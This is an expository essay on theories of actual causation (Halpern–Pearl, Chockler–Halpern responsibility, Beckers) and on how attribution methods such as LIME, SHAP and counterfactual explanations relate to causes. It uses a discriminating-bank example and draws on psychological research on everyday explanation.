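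One worry is that a modeller could choose variables to get the culprit they want. In an example of Halpern's, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match in it, and either would have been enough to burn it down. In the simplest model, the lightning and the match together are the cause. If we add three variables, for a fire due to the lightning alone, to the match alone, and to both, then the lightning and the match are each causes. If we add only the variable for a fire due to the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match isn't part of one. By symmetry, adding only the variable for a fire due to the lightning alone would make the match the only cause. Halpern defends these results by arguing that the variables we include express what we care about.

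This defence is not very convincing for the arsonist, who did the same thing in every version. But the bank's credit check is a separate step that the bank either carries out or does not, whereas "match without lightning" in the forest case is only a combination of two other variables, and it is hard to say what intervening on it alone would mean. If an auditor made the Old Boys' Club Bank's software record that a man with bad credit had not failed his check, the bank would lend to him. The mirror bank has no such record to change. The two sets of equations therefore give different predictions about interventions, and we can find out which is true of a given bank. The one-equation model omits the step at issue in the dispute about Alice, although it is not false. Deciding which intermediate steps to include is harder for a trained network, which nobody designed step by step.

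### Degrees of responsibility

In Halpern's definition, a fact is either a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. A cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

```
1/(k + 1)
```

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on this one. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner passes the but-for test, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The degrees do not have to add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one.

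Chockler and Halpern based the scale on the 2001 definition, which allows witnesses to take values they did not have, and the scale counts these changes. When the two stones hit the bottle together, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because her throw matters only once we remove Billy's. When her stone gets there first, her responsibility is 1, because "Billy hits" is already "no" and nothing needs changing. They add that one might reject this scenario as unreasonable, because it requires Billy's accurate throw to miss. If we reject it, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 again.

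At the Old Boys' Club Bank, Alice's gender has a responsibility of 1 and her credit has a responsibility of 0. The one-equation model ignores how the bank reached its decision, and under it this measure too splits responsibility evenly, giving 1/2 to each.

The scale also helps with outcomes that depend on a threshold. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. What caused their death depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them:

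| Amount that kills the fish | Without A's 100 kg | Without B's 60 kg | Cause (2015 definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | fish live | fish live | A; B |
| 80 kg | fish live | fish die | A |
| 50 kg | fish die | fish die | A and B together |

The companies' contributions are the same in every row, so the size of a contribution does not determine whether it was a cause. A similar point applies to an applicant whose score falls below a lender's cut-off for several reasons. Halpern is unsure whether company B should count as a cause in the middle row. The law would typically treat it as contributing to the death of the fish, and he suggests that a measure of responsibility or blame may handle this case better than a yes-or-no verdict.

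Chockler and Halpern define "blame" as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their action to have, given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be loaded, each has a blame of 1/10. Neither responsibility nor blame is a moral judgement here, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had.

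Some evidence suggests that the responsibility scale matches how people think. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people judged members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. The scale predicted these judgements better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number. This supports the scale for shared tasks like this, but does not show that people would apply it to a bank's software.

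### From causes to explanations

Someone who knows every cause of an outcome may still not know what to tell another person. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what the person asking considers possible. A fact, or a set of facts, explains an outcome to someone if

- the person already knows that the outcome occurred;
- in every situation the person considers possible in which the facts hold, they are a cause of the outcome, perhaps with some extra facts included;
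- no smaller set of the facts would do;
- the person does not yet know that the facts hold, but considers it possible.

Suppose an auditor knows the Old Boys' Club Bank's procedure and that it has refused an applicant, but nothing else about the applicant. The applicant could be a man with bad credit, a woman with good credit or a woman with bad credit. "The applicant is a woman" is an explanation, because gender is a cause in both cases where it is true. "The applicant has bad credit" is not, because it might be true of a woman whose credit the bank never checked. "The applicant is a man with bad credit" is also an explanation. Being male did not cause the refusal, but the auditor needs to know the applicant is a man to tell that bad credit caused it.

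Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations, and measure the goodness of each as the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. If equal numbers of men and women with bad credit apply, "bad credit" is a partial explanation with a goodness of 1/2. In their own example, "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" does not fully explain her suntan, since the weather there might have been bad and she might have used a tanning salon. If there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, given that she went there and has a tan, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

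Alice's situation is the reverse of the auditor's. She knows her gender and credit record, but not the bank's procedure. If she also knew the procedure, the definition would leave nothing to explain, because she would already have every relevant fact. Halpern and Pearl's general definition covers people who are uncertain about the causal model, and it lets an explanation include part of that model. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, but not that asbestos causes lung cancer. That person needs to hear about the link between asbestos and cancer, not about Johansson's job. Likewise, Alice already knows that she is a woman with bad credit, and needs to hear that the bank checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else.

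This definition describes what would explain an outcome to a listener, but it does not include a speaker. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker who chooses what to say by considering how the listener will interpret it. Both approaches still need a theory of causes, and Halpern and Pearl note that another definition of cause could replace theirs.

### Rival definitions

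Beckers objects to how philosophers and computer scientists typically define actual causation, which is to find examples where the existing definition gives the wrong answer and write a new one that handles them correctly. He doubts that this will ever produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. He starts instead from an old idea in legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

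Roughly, Beckers defines a fact as a cause if it meets two conditions. First, the fact and some other actual facts together guarantee the outcome along a particular route through the model. Second, if some alternative replaced the fact, the outcome would not be guaranteed along that route or any part of it. Halpern requires the outcome itself to be different in the imagined case, whereas Beckers requires only that the chosen facts no longer guarantee it.

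Under his definition, as under Halpern's, Alice's gender is a cause of her refusal and her bad credit is not. Being a woman guarantees a refusal whatever the other variables are, while being a man does not. Bad credit also guarantees a refusal, but by different routes for men and women, so it is not sufficient along any single route. Adding Alice's gender would determine the route, but her credit would then be unnecessary because her gender is sufficient without it.

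The two definitions disagree about a story by the philosophers Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in murdering someone. They all shoot at once, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. For one gang member, the equations are

```
member shoots = leader acts
victim dies   = leader acts OR member shoots
```

If the leader had done nothing, nobody would have shot, so his action passes the but-for test. If the member had not shot, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim, and no witness changes this. The leader's action is therefore the only cause under Halpern's definition. The member's shot is not part of a larger cause either, because the leader's action is sufficient alone and condition 3 removes anything added to it. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable", since a court would want to convict the gang members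 too. Under Beckers's definition, the member's shot is a cause because it guaranteed the death and not shooting would not have guaranteed it.

A lender's software could easily have this structure. Suppose it refuses anyone who has a low income or a risk flag, and another part of the program flags exactly those with a low income. By Halpern's definition, only the low income causes such a refusal. By Beckers's definition, the flag is also a cause. Beckers seems to have the better answer about the gang, but in the lending case it is less obvious that either answer is wrong, perhaps because a flag can't be blamed for anything.

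On a production account, a fact is a cause if a process leads from it to the effect, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Urbaniak and colleagues trace Alice's refusal through the bank's equations and find that the gender term of the third equation produced it. Her credit could have affected the decision only through "check-failed", which was "no", so her credit played no part in producing the refusal. Gender is therefore the cause on a production account too.

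These accounts have more difficulty with absences. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of a typing error that a clerk would have corrected if she had not been on leave. Her absence passes the but-for test, but no process leads from it to the refusal. In 2004, Ned Hall responded to cases like this by arguing that we use the word "cause" for two concepts, production and dependence. On this pluralist view, the clerk's absence caused the refusal in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production. Beckers is a pluralist about explanations in a more practical sense. He thinks the right kind depends on the purpose, so someone who wants to know which action guarantees a result needs a different explanation from someone who wants to change a result they already have.

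In one of Beckers's examples, two people must both approve a job applicant. One rejects everyone who is religious, and the other rejects everyone who is not. A religious applicant is rejected but would also have been rejected without being religious, so religion is not a but-for cause. But if we hold the second person's approval fixed, a non-religious applicant would get the job. Religion is therefore a cause of the rejection under both Halpern's and Beckers's definitions, which seems right. Beckers argues from this case that fairness tests should look for actual causes, because a test based on but-for dependence would not detect the discrimination.

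In another example, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have anyway. If the model has one variable for each track, its equations have the same form as those of the hiring case. If we hold "train on left track" at "no", the train would not have arrived had the engineer left the switch alone, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival, although most people think it was not one.

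Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causation must involve more than equations. He proposed adding information about what is normal, which also influences people's causal judgements. This lets him set aside the verdict on the switch, because a train not taking the left-hand track when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened. But under the Old Boys' Club Bank's own rules, it is also abnormal for a man with bad credit to pass its check. Anyone who excuses the engineer on grounds of normality therefore has to explain why the same grounds don't excuse the bank.

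### How often the definitions disagree

Defenders of actual causation can reply that such puzzles are rare in practice. Halpern proves that all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition agree whenever a single fact passes the but-for test, which he considers arguably the most common case. Beckers reports a widespread consensus that passing the test is enough to be a cause, and his own definition is consistent with it. Only one of the four kinds of applicant at the two banks, Alice's, requires more than the but-for test, and Halpern, Beckers and the production account agree on her case.

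Beckers also went through Halpern's own examples and found only one where their definitions disagree, if parts of causes count as causes. In that example, five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. Under a complicated rule, the round-up wins because the first two people vote for it, although the other three vote against. By Halpern's definition, all five votes are causes or parts of causes. Halpern agrees with Beckers that only the first two should be, and gets this result by adding variables that represent which part of the rule decided the vote.

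This is good evidence that the definitions rarely conflict on the examples philosophers discuss, but those examples are not a sample of real decisions. Overdetermination may well be common in lending, since an applicant with a low income, large debts and several missed payments could have been refused for any one of them. The definitions usually disagree only mildly in such cases. In a simple case where each reason would have sufficed, Beckers counts each as a cause and Halpern counts them as parts of one joint cause, which makes little difference to an applicant who hears about all three. The disagreement becomes serious when one sufficient reason also brings about another, as with the gang leader and the risk flag.

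## What attribution scores and counterfactual explanations say

Most explanations of single AI decisions are attribution scores or counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard methods produce both by sending inputs to a system and recording its outputs. These methods therefore cannot distinguish the Old Boys' Club Bank from the mirror bank, but they do give Alice some information, much of it true.

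### LIME

LIME explains an output by imitating the system in the neighbourhood of one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, gets the system's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, write this as a search for the simple model g that minimises

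```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)
```

Here f is the system, L measures how badly g approximates f near the original input, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes complexity.

Only four inputs are possible at Alice's bank. If we give them equal weight, the best-fitting linear model is

```
refusal = 1/4 + 1/2 × (gender = female) + 1/2 × (credit = bad)
```

So gender and credit each score 1/2. Giving more weight to inputs close to Alice's would change the scores, but they would stay equal because the two features play symmetrical roles in the bank's decisions. The linear model also fits poorly. It predicts a refusal value of 5/4 for Alice and 1/4 for a man with good credit, when the true values are 1 and 0. Because it adds the features' effects, it cannot reproduce a rule under which either feature is enough for refusal.

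### SHAP and the average prediction

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses a result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 about how cooperating players should divide what they earn together. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

Imagine learning an applicant's features one at a time. Before we know any of them, the best guess at the output is the average over all applicants. Each feature we learn moves the guess, until we know them all and have the system's actual output. How far a feature moves the guess depends on what we already knew, so SHAP takes the average over every order in which we could learn the features. Let N be the set of all n features, and v(S) the expected output when we know only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is then

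```
φ(i) = sum, over every set S of features that leaves out i, of

       |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!
       --------------------- × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
                n!
```

The bracket is the change that feature i makes when we already know S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula reduces to

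```
φ(1) = 1/2 × [v(1) − v(none)] + 1/2 × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]
```

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Two players who always make the same difference get the same share. A player who never makes a difference gets nothing. If we combine two games into one, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two original games.

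The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. Programs then estimate the scores from a random sample of the sets, but a shortcut gives exact scores for models built from decision trees.

### Two ways to remove a feature

To calculate v(S), the method has to leave out the features that are not in S, but the model needs a value for every input. Conditional removal takes the missing values from applicants who match the applicant in question on the features in S. Interventional removal takes them from applicants in general, whether or not they match. The two give the same result if the features are statistically independent.

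Suppose half of a bank's applicants are wealthy, the same half rent safety deposit boxes, and a model approves the wealthy applicants based only on their wealth. If approval counts as 1, a wealthy applicant's result is 1/2 above the average. With conditional removal, learning that an applicant rents a box raises the expected approval from 1/2 to 1, just as learning that the applicant is wealthy does, so each feature scores 1/4. With interventional removal, the box alone leaves the expected approval at 1/2, so the box scores 0 and wealth scores 1/2.

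The second answer correctly describes what the model uses. But the method gets it by running the model on data for wealthy people without a box, and there aren't any such people. A model's output may be meaningless for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree about which method to use. Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommended interventional removal for almost every purpose, because conditional removal confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas and colleagues preferred conditional removal for risk management, because interventional removal uses unrealistic inputs. The case for interventional removal is stronger when the question is what caused an output, because a feature that the model ignores can't have caused its output.

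### Scores for Alice and Bob

Assume that half of the Old Boys' Club Bank's applicants are women, half have bad credit, and the two are independent. The four kinds of applicant are then equally common, and both kinds of removal give the same scores. Let the output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. The bank refuses three of the four kinds, so the average is 3/4 and Alice's refusal lies 1/4 above it. Since the bank refuses all women and everyone with bad credit, either fact about Alice is enough to predict her refusal:

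```
v(none)              = 3/4
v(gender)            = 1
v(credit)            = 1
v(gender and credit) = 1

gender: 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/8
credit: 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/8
```

Whichever feature we learn first gets the whole 1/4, and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders. The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

| Applicant | Output minus average | Gender score | Credit score |
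|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | −3/4 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| Man, bad credit (Bob) | 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| Woman, good credit | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| Woman, bad credit (Alice) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The scores in the first three rows fit the actual causes well. Bob's bad credit caused the bank to refuse him and has a large positive score, while his gender has a negative score because the bank refuses men less often than average. Only Alice's scores do not indicate the cause.

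The mirror bank makes the same four decisions, so its table is identical. Sarpong and Commey list this property as an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires models that compute the same function to have the same attributions. Exact Shapley scores and several other popular methods satisfy it. Such methods cannot be right about the cause of Alice's refusal at both banks. The axiom is still attractive because an explanation shouldn't change when an engineer rewrites a program in an equivalent form.

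Alice's two scores are equal for any mix of applicants, but their size depends on the mix. If 90% of applicants were women, the bank would refuse 95% of applicants and her scores would shrink to 1/40 each. If only women applied, the average refusal would be 1 and both scores would be 0. The bank would still be refusing Alice for being a woman, but SHAP only explains differences from the average, and her refusal would no longer differ from it.

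SHAP can distinguish the banks if we give it the intermediate step. Suppose we apply it to the Old Boys' Club Bank's third equation, with "check-failed" as an extra input and interventional removal. Credit does not appear in that equation, so it scores 0. If we know only that Alice did not fail a check, the expected refusal is 1/2, because half of applicants are men and would get the loan. Hence

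```
gender:       1/2 × (1 − 3/4)   + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) =  3/8
check-failed: 1/2 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1)   = −1/8
credit:                                              0
```

At the mirror bank, the same procedure assigns 3/8 to credit and 0 to gender. So the tie in Alice's scores arises because the method was applied only to inputs and outputs, not because of Shapley's averaging.

### A bank that leaves some decisions to chance

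Urbaniak and colleagues also calculate scores for a version of the bank that acts partly at random. It checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5% of the time, and a woman who passes is unlucky 10% of the time. The probabilities of refusal are:

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.000 (Alice) | 0.820 |
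| Man | 0.955 (Bob) | 0.100 |

The average is 0.719. SHAP assigns 0.174 to Alice's credit and 0.107 to her gender, although there is an 80% chance that the bank never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between bad credit and failing the check, but in their model the two features that SHAP scores are independent. A simpler reason is that learning about Alice's bad credit moves the expected output further than learning her gender, because applicants with bad credit get a loan 2.3% of the time on average and women 9% of the time.

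This ranking is correct as a statement about tendencies. Good credit would have raised Alice's chance of a loan from 0 to 18%, whereas being a man would have raised it only to 4.5%. Someone advising women with bad credit should therefore focus on the credit first. But if Alice wants to know why the bank refused her, the ranking is probably the wrong way round.

Bob's scores are 0.343 for credit and −0.107 for gender. Urbaniak and colleagues object that gender gets the same magnitude for both applicants even though it affected Alice much more than Bob. The magnitudes are equal because there are as many men as women among the applicants, which puts the average halfway between the two groups. Alice and Bob have the same credit, so they are equally far from the average on opposite sides. If 80% of applicants were women, the average would be closer to the women. Gender would then score 0.043 for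 Alice and −0.171 for Bob, so it would seem to matter four times as much for Bob.

Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed Causal SHAP in 2020 to account for causal relations between features. When it fixes a feature, it also adjusts the features that this one influences. If a higher income leads to larger savings, for example, fixing income at a high value also raises the filled-in savings, and part of their effect is attributed to income. For Alice and Bob, Causal SHAP produces the same scores as ordinary SHAP. Gender and credit don't influence each other at this bank, so both methods fill in the same values.

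Urbaniak and colleagues then add "check-failed" as a third input. Alice's credit still scores highest, at 0.176, compared with 0.097 for gender and 0.007 for the check. The extra input helps less than it did at the bank without chance because it doesn't show whether the bank carried out a check at all. Someone with bad credit and no failed check was not checked and is therefore certain to be refused, so credit remains informative. Causal SHAP gives no scores for Bob because it would need the output for someone with good credit who failed the check, which the bank's rules make impossible.

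Causal SHAP does correct other mistakes. In another of Urbaniak and colleagues' examples, a signal X influences M, which influences Y, and a model predicts X from M and Y. The best prediction uses only M. In a case where all three variables equal 1, ordinary SHAP with conditional removal gives Y a score of 0.139 because Y carries information about X. Causal SHAP gives Y a score of 0 and M the full 0.357. Urbaniak and colleagues count M's score as an error too, since M is an effect of X and not a cause of it. But the model's output depends only on M, so the score is correct as an explanation of the output, though not of the signal.

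### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for AI decisions in 2018. Their method searches for an input that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different output. It looks for the input c that minimises

```
(penalty if c does not get the desired output) + λ × (distance from c to the original)
```

where λ sets the balance between the two. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives the example of Sara, who is 25, earns $60,000, has savings of $20,000 and cannot get a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it with $4,000 more income, or $4,000 more savings, or if she were six years younger.

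Changing one feature would not get Alice the loan, so the closest successful applicant differs from her in both gender and credit. Her explanation is "a man with good credit would have got the loan". This is true, but it mentions both features without singling out gender as the cause. The mirror bank would send her the same sentence. Bob would learn that he would have got the loan with good credit, and a woman with good credit would learn that a man like her would have got it. These two explanations do identify the cause, because in each case a single fact passes the but-for test.

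Later versions of the method often suggest only changes that a person could realistically make. Such versions would still give Bob his explanation, but they would give none to the woman with good credit. Her gender was the only cause of the refusal, and they cannot suggest that she become a man.

Baron assesses counterfactual explanations against three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for them: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future. He uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of cause, under which one variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. He argues that by this standard a counterfactual explanation always contains some causal information, because changing the features it names changes the output. If the output changes only when several features change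 together, he calls each of them part of a cause.

Baron objects that nobody can guarantee that the information in a counterfactual explanation is complete. The explanation reports only the smallest changes that would have reversed the decision, so it omits any feature that would have needed a larger change. Baron imagines Alex, who suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. If the bank defines distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change of income or savings, race will never appear in an explanation, even if it was a cause. A definition chosen in good faith could also leave race out. The omission does little harm to someone looking for advice, but Alex needs to know whether race was a cause to decide whether to contest the refusal.

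Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would be a searchable database of every cause and part of a cause, and the second would give the usual counterfactuals as practical advice. He leaves open whether computers could produce the first list in a reasonable time, since they would have to try an enormous number of combinations. The proposal also needs a condition like Halpern's third, which keeps irrelevant facts out of a cause. Without it, Bob's suburb would count as part of a cause, because changing his credit and his suburb together gets him the loan. The same would be true of every other feature on the form.

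With that condition added, Alex would find out about race. Alice would learn at both banks that gender and credit were each part of a single cause. Baron's repair makes the search over inputs more thorough, but it still uses only the inputs and the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues argue that attribution scores and counterfactual explanations measure different aspects of causation. They read counterfactual explanations as tests of necessity, which is whether the output would change if we changed a feature and kept the others as they are. They read the scores from LIME and SHAP as estimates of sufficiency, which is whether the output would stay the same if we kept the feature and changed the others.

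In one of their examples, a model outputs yes when 0.45*a* + 0.1*b* is at least 0.5, and *a* and *b* are both 1. LIME and SHAP give *a* a much higher score because its coefficient is larger. But lowering *a* to 0.88 changes the output, and so does lowering *b* to 0.49. Someone who looked only at the scores could easily dismiss *b*, even though the output depended on it.

Mothilal and colleagues then tested how often the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were necessary or sufficient. They used 200 cases from each of three public datasets about income and credit. To measure necessity, they counted how often two counterfactual methods could reverse the prediction by changing only one highly ranked feature. To measure sufficiency, they kept that feature fixed and let the methods change all the others.

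The highly ranked features often scored low on both necessity and sufficiency. In the German-Credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three reached a necessity of 50%, and they were often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together reversed the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero in two of the three datasets. In the third, from the lender LendingClub, the dominant feature was a loan grade that the lender had calculated from credit scores and other information. Changing the feature that LIME ranked first was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual there, but even the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% with one of the two methods.

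These figures make the scores look somewhat worse than they are. Changing 17 features together should be expected to alter the decision more often than changing one. The measure of necessity also falls when the researchers ask for several different counterfactuals per case. A grade with seven levels has only six other values, so a request for eight counterfactuals that change only the grade must partly fail. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, as we would hope. Still, the study is good evidence against telling an applicant that changing the top-ranked feature would have changed the decision.

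The methods also ranked features differently. Mothilal and colleagues examined a model that used over 200 features to predict whether a hospital would admit a patient. The highest-ranked features were demographic under SHAP, the patient's main complaint under LIME, and triage information under DiCE, a counterfactual method.

Necessity and sufficiency do not separate Alice's features either, since each is sufficient for a refusal and neither is necessary.

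### What scores are good for

Attribution scores still correctly describe how an output differs from a reference point, as long as the comparison is clear. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Compared with a reference of (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. Compared with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The bank's decisions have the same form if 1 stands for "male" in the first input and "good credit" in the second. Compared with a woman with bad credit, the scores attribute a successful man's loan equally to his gender and his credit. Compared with Bob, a man with bad credit, they attribute it entirely to his credit. The two results don't conflict, and someone who knows the reference point can use either.

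Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy separates attribution from causal feature analysis, the study of how a prediction would change under an intervention. They write that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and that are true even less often. They call confusing attribution with causal analysis a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. They also cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreements often reflect the methods' assumptions rather than the model.

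Their distinction differs slightly from the one between attribution and actual causation. At the bank with chance, an analyst could correctly report that good credit would have helped Alice more than being a man would have. That report describes the effects of interventions, but it leaves open which fact caused her refusal. The warning about associations also applies less to interventional removal when the question is about the model's own output, because the method then changes the model's inputs and averages the effects. The result is causal information, but it describes how a feature tends to affect the output in a case like this one.

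Developers often need to know a model's tendencies. If the scores for a tumour detector are highest on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the developer has found a fault in how the model would treat many scans, and it is worth fixing whether or not the label was the actual cause of any particular diagnosis.

Auditors can use scores in a similar way. At the Old Boys' Club Bank and at the mirror bank, the average size of the gender score across the four kinds of applicant is 1/4. At a bank that considered only credit, every gender score would be 0 if the auditor used interventional removal. With conditional removal, a correlation between gender and credit could make this bank appear to discriminate. An auditor who uses interventional removal, and doesn't calculate the average from women alone, would correctly find that both the Old Boys' Club Bank and the mirror bank discriminate.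 To decide whether Alice's own refusal was discriminatory, the auditor would have to find out whether the bank looked at her credit.

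## What people expect when they ask why

Alice cannot tell from being refused whether her bank works like the Old Boys' Club Bank or like the mirror bank. Whether she would want to know is a question for psychologists. Since the 1950s, they have studied how people explain everyday events, and more recently researchers have tested explanations of AI decisions on lay users. Tim Miller bases much of his criticism of XAI on the older research, but that research supports some claims about what people want much better than others.

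### Why this rather than that

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question implies a "rather than" followed by a foil, the alternative outcome that the person asking has in mind. His example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the foil is a conventional war, the answer is that invading one Pacific island after another would have cost hundreds of thousands of lives. If the foil is dropping a bomb on North Korea in 1951, the answer is that the United States had no reason in 1945 to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The war with Japan was also necessary for the decision, but nobody mentions it in answer to the first question, because the two countries would have been at war either way.

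On Hilton's account, an explanation identifies what differs between the actual case and the foil. This works for Bob, who differs from a successful male applicant only in his credit. It helps less with Alice, who differs from every successful applicant in both gender and credit.

The alternative people have in mind also affects whether they call something a cause. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes an experiment about a runner who sprains an ankle, takes painkiller A, becomes tired and loses a race. Participants who knew of a painkiller B without side effects judged that A had caused the defeat. When B also caused fatigue, participants thought A had less causal impact.

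Painkiller A made the runner tired in both stories. By Halpern's definition it is a cause of the fatigue in both, because we can hold "takes painkiller B" at its actual value, "no". The equations have the same form as those for the railway switch, where the definition also counts something as a cause even though the outcome would have been the same without it. The participants seem to have cared about both what produced the outcome and whether it would have been different, which would count against the claim that people simply look for actual causes.

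### One cause out of many

People rarely list every cause they know of, partly because they follow the ordinary rules of conversation, which include not telling listeners what they already know. In an experiment reported in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the listener knew about it. Similarly, under Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, a fact cannot explain anything to someone who already knows it.

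People also prefer causes that are abnormal. In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed that people use abnormality to pick out "the" cause from all the necessary conditions, and supported this with two experiments. Kahneman and Tversky (1982) found a related pattern in how people imagine events turning out differently. Their participants read about a man who died in a car crash at a junction on his way home from work. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left work at an unusual time. When asked to complete a thought beginning "if only", participants tended to imagine the unusual feature being different. Hardly anyone imagined him reaching the junction a few seconds earlier or later, although that would also have saved him.

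Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, trace a period of research back to this study. Its main idea was that surprising events, especially bad ones, make people imagine how things could have gone differently, and that what they imagine influences whom or what they blame.

Whether someone could have controlled an event matters as well. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues published an experiment in 1991 about a man who gets home too late to save his sick wife because of several delays on the way. Most participants imagined the story without a delay he had chosen, such as stopping at a bar, rather than one he couldn't control.

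But the event people would undo is not always the one they call the cause. David Mandel and Darrin Lehman found in 1996 that people asked what caused a car crash tend to name a drunk driver, while people asked how it could have been avoided tend to say that the victim could have driven home another way. The drunk driver and the victim's route both pass the but-for test, so both are causes by Halpern's definition, but people choose between them depending on the question. A lender that tells an applicant what would have led to a loan is answering the question about avoidance.

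People seem to think of causes more readily than of alternatives. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that people who reflect on an imagined bad event spontaneously produce twice as many causal explanations of it as thoughts about how it might have gone differently.

### Norms and causal judgements

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser wrote a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them but professors are not, and she has sent repeated reminders. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

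Assuming these were the last two pens, the receptionist would have had one if either person had left theirs on the desk. Each action therefore passes the but-for test, and the equations do not distinguish them. The only difference is that the professor broke a rule. Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgements directly influence causal judgements. On a rival view, people first reach a neutral causal judgement and then adjust it when they want to blame or praise someone. Participants may also have understood "Professor Smith caused the problem" as an accusation, in which case the experiment is better evidence of how people use the word "caused" than of how they think about causes.

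On any of these readings, we should be careful with intuitions about Alice. Many people who read about the Old Boys' Club Bank will feel that her gender caused the refusal. They may feel this because the bank never looked at her credit, or because lenders should not reject women for being women. We can separate these possibilities using the mirror bank, which rejected her for her credit before gender came into it. If people blame her gender there too, they are judging by the norm and not the actual cause.

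The preference for controllable causes could have the opposite effect. Alice has more control over her credit than over her gender, so people might name her credit even at the Old Boys' Club Bank, where it had no influence on the decision.

### Kelley's covariation model

The most influential early theory of everyday explanation made no use of norms or imagined alternatives. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people find causes in roughly the way scientists do, by checking what is present when an effect occurs and absent when it does not. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. Kelley thought that we consider three kinds of information:

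| Information | Question | What the answer "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Do other people laugh at this comedian? | Something about John caused it |
| Distinctiveness | Does John laugh at other comedians? | Something about the comedian caused it |
| Consistency | Has John laughed at this comedian before? | Something about this occasion caused it |

If nobody else laughs at this comedian, John laughs at no other, and he has always laughed at this one, the cause is something about John and the comedian together. Kelley compared the procedure to analysis of variance, a statistical technique for separating the effects of several factors in an experiment.

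Kelley's model is about a particular event, but it uses general patterns as evidence. A person who reasoned only in this way could not distinguish the Old Boys' Club Bank from the mirror bank, and neither can XAI methods that work from a record of inputs and outputs.

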